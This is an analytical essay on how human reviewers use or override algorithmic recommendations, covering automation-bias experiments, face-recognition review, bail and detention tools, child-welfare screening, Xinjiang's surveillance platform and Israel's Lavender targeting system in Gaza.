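In a 2023 study, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to assess teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in this task, but participants may still have relied too much on both sources.

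A second study varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Selective adherence is the term for following advice mainly when it matches a belief about a group. A third study, with Dutch civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert to bias.

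An override rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose software wrongly flags 50 people from each of two groups, and reviewers reject 40 of the wrong flags in one group and 10 in the other. They have caught half of the errors overall, but 40 of the 50 people still wrongly flagged belong to the second group.

Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but participants in 2019 experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed racial bias in how they used it, according to Green's later review. If users raise their estimate of one defendant's risk more than another's after seeing the same score, the results will be unequal even if the score itself is fair.

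Police officers also seem to prefer advice that confirms their own view. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing, and the officers trusted and followed those that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement. This preference is broader than selective adherence, because a hunch about a case need not involve a stereotype. Officers who trust their hunches could correct faulty software, but they would probably also reject good advice when their hunches are wrong.

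### Fair and discriminatory recommendations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a system that they knew could discriminate. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

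The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well, so they had a reason to choose accurately.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either system every time.

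This weak influence still changed which applicants benefited. Participants who worked alone favoured women on average. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. A small influence repeated over thousands of decisions can reverse which group is disadvantaged, so frequent overrides do not prove that reviewers have removed a system's bias.

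Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. Their measurements support only part of this, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as strongly without an AI as with one. In the centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

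The headline of HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* indicates that people's choices followed the AI's bias more closely in a résumé-screening experiment at the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, which may explain the difference, because participants had no professional reason to prefer one of the four and could follow the recommendation.

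### Why a face search returns lookalikes

Face recognition is a useful case for studying human review because the evidence is on the screen and researchers know the right answer. An officer submits a photograph, and the software scores each face in a database for similarity to it and displays the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list. The officer then decides whether any of them is the same person. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes how staff at the Australian Passport Office use these lists to look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. Most applicants are honest, so usually nobody on the list matches.

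The wrong faces on the list are hard to reject because the software selected them for their resemblance to the applicant. Among a million strangers, a few will look very much like any given person. A search set to return eight faces will return eight even when the person is not in the database.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of photographs that the passport office's own software had selected from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant, which for adults was about ten years old on average. In the main comparison, participants had 18 seconds for each list.

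| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Anyone who always answers "not on the list" (calculated) | – | 50% |

The review staff had worked at the office for eight years on average and used the software daily, but they did no better than untrained people. Someone who always answered that the applicant was not on the list would have scored slightly higher than either group but caught no frauds. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent and were unrelated to years of service.

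In an earlier study by other researchers, people made errors on about 30 per cent of line-ups of ten faces. Humans had assembled those line-ups from a much smaller pool, and the photographs were taken on the same day. White and colleagues attribute some of the difference in error rates to the age of the passport photographs, but their participants also struggled with lists that contained no match, where the age of the photographs could not matter. They conclude that searching a very large database makes the reviewer's task harder. An agency that adds records to its platform may therefore help the software find the right person but also give reviewers more convincing wrong candidates.

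The make-up of the database may also affect performance. Participants did better on non-white applicants (52.3 per cent) than on white ones (48.1 per cent), the opposite of what similar studies usually find. White and colleagues suggest that, because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, the software may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants.

Lists used in laboratory experiments contain the right person far more often than real ones. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If reviewers wrongly picked a face from half of the lists without a match, they would suspect about 200 honest applicants for every fraudulent one. Real reviewers seldom see a match, so they probably choose a face less readily, which would protect honest applicants but let more frauds through.

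Matching a face to a photograph is difficult even when the person is present. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes another experiment, in which passport officers compared photographs with live people and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else.

### The effect of a stated match

Some systems go further than a list and tell the officer that two faces match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people", and were told that the labels came from either a computer or a human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were unrelated to whether the faces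 actually matched.

| Label | Different people wrongly matched | Same person correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The source of the label made almost no difference, although 18 per cent of volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about computers. The Dutch teacher studies also found that advice from an algorithm and from an expert had similar effects.

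Howard and colleagues then found that the labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces the same person. In the middle of the scale, the change amounted to a full step, enough to move someone from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". Volunteers did not become worse at telling people apart, as they would have if the labels had distracted them from the faces. Telling reviewers to look harder at the faces may therefore do little good.

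Telling people to ignore the software may not work either. Fysh and Bindemann, in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, used labels that were right on 60 per cent of trials, wrong on 20 per cent and "unresolved" on the rest. According to a later paper, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants were less accurate when the label was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to disregard it. The later paper's own main result was that people relied more on automation under time pressure.

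*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm's labels when the faces were masked. Blurred street photographs could plausibly have the same effect. Officers most need other evidence when working with such images, because the software may also be least reliable on them.

### When a person and software do worse together

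*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that face recognition software can still help reviewers when impostors are rare, as they are at a border, but it also reports a risk of bias. Ideally, reviewers would correct the software's errors and defer to it when they were wrong themselves. In the few face-matching studies that tested this, people and software together fell well short of that.

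Other fields show a similar pattern. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better.

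Suppose software proposes 100 matches and 90 are right. A reviewer rejects four of the ten wrong matches and nine of the 90 right ones. With the reviewer, 85 decisions are correct, five fewer than if the agency had accepted every match, so an analyst who counted only accuracy would remove the reviewer.

But the number of wrong matches accepted has fallen from ten to six. If each match led to an arrest, four innocent people would have stayed free, but nine suspects would have been missed. Whether that is a better result depends on how dangerous the suspects are and whether officers can find them another way. Vaccaro and her colleagues show that adding a reviewer often lowers accuracy, which is a strong reason not to assume that review improves decisions. Review may still be worth having when one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

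### Remedies and what they cost

Having reviewers decide first prevents the software's answer from influencing their initial judgement. Howard and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the possible benefit. Volunteers made 19 wrong matches in 100 without a false "same person" label, compared with 25 with one. On pairs that did match, they made about two fewer correct matches in 100 without the label. These figures compare separate groups whose margins of error overlap slightly, so the benefit may be smaller. Much of it could also disappear once reviewers see the software's answer. In the simulated drone strikes described earlier, people answered first and still reversed most of their identifications that conflicted with the robot's.

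Howard and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement, in which an examiner and the algorithm reach separate decisions and a third party combines them. Studies of face identification have found gains from combining decisions this way. This arrangement requires the agency to pay for another person's time and to have a rule for disagreements.

Some software shows how strongly it favours an answer, which is meant to help people judge when to trust it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw graded advice for every applicant, and even a large difference in grades had little effect on their choices. This evidence is indirect, because a grade for an applicant is not a probability that the recommendation is wrong. White and colleagues shuffled the faces on their lists, so their results do not show whether ranking the candidates would help reviewers or simply draw them to the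 first face.

Explanations have done little to help people judge automated advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, each recommendation came with an explanation of how every characteristic had affected it, but participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on officers' trust. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine say that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Romeo and Conti, in a 2025 review of automation bias, also raise the risk that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust.

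The evidence for accountability is more favourable. *Computer Says No* (2021) reviews earlier research which found that people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also cites a finding that social accountability reduces this bias, and suggests that this matters for visible decision-makers such as judges. Closer examination takes time, and neither paper reports how many correct recommendations accountable people reject. *Computer Says No* notes that reducing the mental load on reviewers also helps, so an agency that adds paperwork to increase accountability could lose some of this benefit.

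The specialist examiners scored about 21 percentage points higher than everyone else in the same 18 seconds. They also chose wrong faces less often without missing more of the right ones. Training may explain the difference, but there were only seven specialists, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training had made them better or whether people with a talent for faces had stayed in the job. Some recommended training methods have failed in tests. Feedback on accuracy and working in groups have done better.

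Choosing the right staff may be cheaper than training everyone. Differences between individuals are large and stable, so White and colleagues propose testing people on realistic lists and giving the work to those who score well. In some offices this would mean taking the task away from experienced employees.

Supervisors could also plant known matches in the real queue, as White and colleagues suggest, mainly to measure errors. Australian review staff checked about 60 lists a day. One planted list a day would add less than 2 per cent to that work and give an agency more than 200 results per officer a year. These results would show which officers accept wrong faces or miss right ones. They would reduce errors only if the agency acted on them, such as by giving feedback or moving people to other work.

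### Caseloads and supervisors

The face experiments lasted less than an hour. Fysh and Bindemann note that people become less accurate at spotting impostors over a single long session and under time pressure, so an officer at the end of a shift could do worse than the laboratory figures suggest. Giving officers more time might not be enough. In White and colleagues' first experiment, students had no time limit but spent only about ten seconds on each list and were wrong more than half the time. Trained examiners benefit from a longer look, but untrained reviewers may not know how to use the extra time.

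Real officials also have options that participants lacked, such as taking fingerprints, telephoning another agency or asking for a document. In the Woodburn arrests, fingerprints could have resolved the conflicting face searches. If participants could only look at the screen again, an agency can learn little from the experiment about reviewers who can and do seek other evidence.

The influence of supervisors is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues paid participants for choosing well, whereas an office may reward people for closing cases. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An official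 who thinks the same way may recognise that a match is doubtful and still approve it because the supervisor wants the case finished.

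## Records of how often officials overrule civilian systems

Experiments leave out most of the deadlines and supervision that officials work under, but administrative records show what officials did with real recommendations. The usual measure is the override rate, which is hard to interpret because a low rate can mean that the software is usually right, that officials defer to it, or that they notice its mistakes but find overriding it too much trouble.

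Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and accept 950 of them.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check every case | 60 | 48 | 2 | 12 |
| Staff reject one case in 20 at random | 60 | 3 | 47 | 57 |
| Staff spot most errors but reject only the worst, because each refusal needs a long form | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

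All three would report 95 per cent agreement. An outsider could tell them apart by finding out what happened to the people concerned, but the decision often makes this impossible to observe. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Randomly assigning cases helps, because officials who receive similar cases should get similar results unless they differ in strictness or skill. A software fault discovered later also helps, because it shows which recommendations were wrong while staff were unaware of the fault.

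### High agreement in Spain and Poland

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate a domestic violence victim's risk of further abuse. An officer asks the victim a series of questions, and the software turns her answers into a score from no risk to extreme risk. The score determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

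Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that this leaves the decision to an algorithm. The rate alone cannot support that conclusion, because officers may have agreed with most of the scores after questioning the women themselves. If officers can only raise a score, the 95 per cent also includes any scores they thought were too high. The figure is also more than ten years old and may not describe what officers do now.

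A more useful figure would be the number of women who were attacked again after an officer left a low score unchanged. As of August 2024, the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas had offered a free, confidential audit several times since 2018. It eventually carried out an external audit with a foundation that works with survivors, and reported that only 35 per cent of women knew their score, which they would need to know to tell an officer that it looked too low. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the program, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

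The evidence about why staff followed the software is better in Poland. From 2014, job centres there used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that received different kinds of help, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). The software took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and counsellors entered the other 16. Counsellors could change the resulting category, but the software recorded the change and they were expected to type a justification, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018).

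In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Yet Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to override the system, which they attribute partly to the policy itself and to how the offices worked.

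They also found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, a counsellor could enter a different answer to one of the 16 questions so that the software produced the category the counsellor wanted, and the log would show no disagreement. A low override rate can therefore occur when staff resist the algorithm as well as when they defer to it.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

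ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain or release people. An officer asks a newly detained person dozens of questions, which can take 30 minutes or more, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The tool then assesses whether the person is likely to flee or to endanger others.

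On 5 June 2017 ICE changed its risk assessment tool so that it could no longer recommend release, only detention or referral to a supervisor. The Department of Homeland Security said this brought the tool into line with an executive order against "catch and release", as reported in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

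In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions before and after that date. Releases fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent of decisions. The executive order came months earlier, so it does not explain a sudden drop in June. But ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation.

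Before the change, officers overrode the tool's advice to release people well over half the time, but almost never overrode its advice to detain them. After the change, they released people against its advice slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule those releases. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost always followed detention advice. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing With Impunity*, also blame the officers' own punitive use of detention. They found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer categories of people over time, and that nearly every migrant ended up in detention without bond.

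The department's inspector general later audited releases that went against the tool. In the 2022 and 2023 financial years ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3 per cent, according to HSToday. The tool had rated 11,608 of them a high flight risk and 328 a high risk to public safety. Auditors examined a sample of 266 releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them.

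In *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, the inspector general recommended that officers document their reasons, "especially when deviating" from the tool. Written reasons would help an auditor distinguish careful releases from careless ones. But asking for fuller reasons for releases than for detentions would make detention the easier choice. A similar sample of the roughly 328,000 cases in which officers agreed with the tool would show whether they had good reasons for agreeing.

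### Judges who disagree with risk scores

American judges depart from automated advice far more often. Pretrial risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and judges can generally reject the advice based on them. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

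*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. Kentucky judges could already see a defendant's risk level, and from June 2011 they also received a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

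The recommendation made a difference even when the score gave judges no new information. Among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge because whoever designed it shares the blame for a bad outcome.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020 to find out whether judges improve on software when they reject its advice. The 62 judges rejected 18 per cent of recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. Despite the higher rejection rate for detention recommendations, judges probably detained slightly more people against the software's advice than they released, because it recommended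 detention in only about 16 per cent of cases.

The researchers could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they relied on the rota, which assigned judges to similar defendants more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases showed roughly how that whole group behaved when free. The researchers extended this pattern across all the judges to estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the software had made the decisions. They then compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone did not count against anyone. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, for example, the software also released 85 per cent, choosing those with the lowest risk scores.

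Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the software. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the software on both accuracy and fairness. They used the information available to the software much as their colleagues did, but made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they placed more importance on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges placed more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

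These results come from one city and use one definition of a good decision. A new arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what a defendant does. The judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little opportunity to learn more about defendants. The study is strong evidence that a right to override does not improve decisions, but judges who questioned defendants properly might do better.

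Judges also differ widely in how often they follow the same kind of advice. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. An average override rate would not show how much a defendant's freedom depended on which judge heard the case.

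Public pressure changes how often officials overrule a system, but it does not necessarily improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Having to answer to voters may have led these judges to choose the option that was safer for themselves.

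### Child-welfare staff and a software fault

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline provides a rare record of how staff behave when software is wrong and nobody has told them. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues analysed 11,802 calls for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Hotline staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a screening tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 and labelled the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation. Staff could still decline to investigate a labelled call if a supervisor agreed.

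Because of a fault, the software sometimes read a family's history as zero and showed the wrong score. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled for mandatory investigation but only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. They overruled the other 43 per cent of mistaken labels, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff were better at noticing risk that the software had missed. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose correct score was higher, and for 15 per cent of the other families investigated.

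Outside the highest scores, staff showed no such clear pattern of correcting scores that were too high. This matters for targeting, where the reviewer's main job is to catch false alarms. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not the child was safe, and most of the differences were small.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* gives several likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff could still read the original records and hear what the caller said, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. Employees hired later might not have done as well. The tool also showed a score without explaining it. An explanation might have exposed the fault or persuaded staff that they did not need to open the records.

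The overrides do not appear to have added racial or economic bias. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced the tool, and staff were no more likely to reject its advice for families in richer neighbourhoods. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) also found that child-welfare workers reduced the racial disparities that the algorithm alone would have produced.

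### Review that served detention in Xinjiang

In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data on residents and sent local officials lists of people it marked as suspicious. Officials checked the people on these lists, but the authorities wanted detentions. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's leaked *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017.

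| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", the official term for internment camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome stated (calculated) | 419 | 2% |

Some of the local figures in the English translation do not add up, so the regional totals are safer to use. If those totals are right, officials cleared at most 419 people, less than 2 per cent.

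Most of the people whom officials did not detain were put under surveillance or could not be detained yet. Reviewers had not decided that the platform was wrong about them, so counting everyone not detained as an override would give an inflated rate of 33 per cent, well above the judges' 18 per cent.

The Party command ordered officials to visit homes and question people, which would normally give a reviewer independent evidence. The officials found that some people had moved away or died, and that some phones and identity papers did not match their users. The command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and told officials to pursue them, whereas a reviewer elsewhere might take such problems as a reason to doubt the flag.

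Officials also had to enter anyone they judged unreliable into the platform for further monitoring. Even a public employee whose check found no problem had to write a guarantee. The platform's tags helped determine how severe a person's punishment should be, and having several tags could increase it. More time or better training would not have protected the people on the list, though it would have made reviewers more thorough, because the purpose of the review was to act on those people.

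### When overruling corrects errors

The recorded rates differ by a factor of ten, but each has a different denominator.

| System and period | What the rate counts | Departures from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| ICE detention tool, financial years 2022 and 2023 | Releases among 339,478 recommendations to detain | 3% |
| VioGén, 2014 study | Automatic scores that officers changed | 5% |
| City bail tool, 2016 to 2020 | Release and detention advice in 37,855 cases | 18% |
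| Allegheny screening tool, 2016 to 2017 | Calls labelled for mandatory investigation that staff declined | 34% |

Officials overruled the systems most often where they had some independence or where the agency treated the score as one factor among several. Judges do not answer to the people who design bail tools, and Allegheny County did not expect staff to follow its score every time. By contrast, ICE officers work under supervisors who can reverse a release, and the agency had built its preference for detention into the software.

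Frequent overruling improved decisions in Allegheny County but made them worse in the bail court, probably in part because the errors were of different kinds. When the Allegheny software lost a family's history, staff could find it in the original records. Bail judges had to predict what a stranger would do over the following months, which they could not look up. This evidence suggests that an officer with access to the licensing office's records might well correct an old address, but would be less reliable at judging whether a pattern of phone calls shows that someone will carry out an attack.

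ICE officers almost never rejected the agency's detention tool when it advised them to detain someone, which is a reason to doubt that deportation officers often reject ELITE's leads. Their override rate could be higher with ELITE, because deciding whom to look for is a different task from deciding whom to hold, but ICE has not published that rate.

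## Testimony and casualty figures from military operations

Armed forces rarely release records like those researchers have used to study bail judges and hotline staff. Most public evidence about targeting software in war comes from officers who talked to journalists and from organisations that count the dead. An officer can describe how little checking took place in one operations room, and a count can show that more civilians died in one period than in another. Linking those deaths to the lack of checking is much harder, because outsiders seldom know which strikes involved the software.

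### Three systems in Gaza

The most detailed account of Israel's systems is *‘Lavender’* (2024), which +972 Magazine published with its sister outlet Local Call about six months after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets spoke to the magazine anonymously.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings that the army believes militants use. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 investigation reported that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically".

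Lavender marks people, and the officers said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then used to find the same characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People who are not militants also change phones and move house, especially during a war.

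Where's Daddy tracked people whom the army had already decided to target and alerted an officer when they seemed to have entered their family home. The alert indicated only where a person was, so even a correct one could lead to a strike on someone whom Lavender had wrongly marked. A strike could also miss a militant whom the army had correctly identified. +972 reports that on several occasions the target was not in the house when the bomb fell, because officers had not checked in real time.

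### From a rating to a bombed house

Before this war, the army reserved strikes on family homes for senior militants. For each one, officers cross-checked evidence of the person's role, found their address and established when they were home. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked.

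About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender. They judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the lists. From then on, according to the officers, nobody had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone.

Officers had one remaining check, which was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He explained that it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. This check could catch an error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

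Another officer defended the short review, saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. But the time available depended partly on staffing and on how fast commanders wanted to strike. Reviewing 37,000 names for 30 minutes each would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. The army might not have had 100 analysts to spare, and information about people's locations could have gone out of date while they worked, but the army still seems to have largely created the shortage of time itself.

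### How well the claims are supported

All of the claims about review during the war rest on anonymous officers, but more of them support some claims than others.

| Claim | Who made it | Israeli military's response |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | Denied that such a kill list exists |
| Officers checked only that a target was male | More than one officer, with B. giving the most detail | Said an analyst must examine every target independently |
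| Review took about 20 seconds | B., about his own work | The same |
| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers | Said it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually |
| Automatic tools produce targets quickly | Officers and the military | Acknowledged in November 2023 |

The officers' testimony carries some weight because their accounts agree, and because few people would invent a story like B.'s, in which he approved bombings while contributing "zero added value". Some officers also defended the system, so the magazine was not collecting only complaints. B., for example, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

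However, six people's accounts can't establish what was normal across an army. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared those accounts with the Guardian, so a Guardian story based on them would not add new witnesses.

The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. General approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. A third person said the tracking systems did not include everyone Lavender had marked until after ground troops entered Gaza, some weeks into the war. The sources may have worked in different units or remembered the dates differently. It is unclear how long the army used the 37,000 names as a strike list.

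### The Israeli replies

The Israeli military told +972 that it did not use AI to incriminate people and that its "auxiliary tools" only assisted officers. It said an analyst had to examine each target independently and verify that it was legitimate under military directives and international law. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the military also said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

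In another statement, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the military said it does not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, whom +972 calls "Col. Yoav". He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The military could reply that the software only ranks people and an analyst identifies them. Yoav also said that people make the final decisions.

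The lecture independently supports the anonymous officers' claim that such a system existed, but it can't confirm how they reviewed its results during the war.

The military describes what its rules require of an analyst, while the officers say the approval given two weeks into the war relieved them of that duty. The text of the approval would show who is right about the rule. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open and how many names they rejected would show what they did in practice. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, the military had not answered the detailed questions the organization sent it in May 2024 for a report on the military's digital tools.

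### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong to the armed groups. As in the hypothetical search of a million people, errors that affect a small share of the population, here about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, can make up a much larger share of the list.

The real number could be well above or below 3,700. If the analysts checked 300 names, for example, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the range would be roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

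The threshold matters more, because a sample taken at a strict threshold does not measure the errors that a lower one adds. B. said that 37,000 was a peak and that the number changed with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. On days when officers ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings, and commanders shouted at them to bring more. Suppose the threshold used for the sample produced 20,000 names, 90 per cent of them right, and a lower one added 17,000, 70 per cent of them right. The full list would then contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 per cent.

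The analysts' standard for a correct result is also uncertain. Someone who had worked with the data science team said the team trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and about civil defence workers. If the analysts applied the same loose definition of "Hamas operative" to their sample, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

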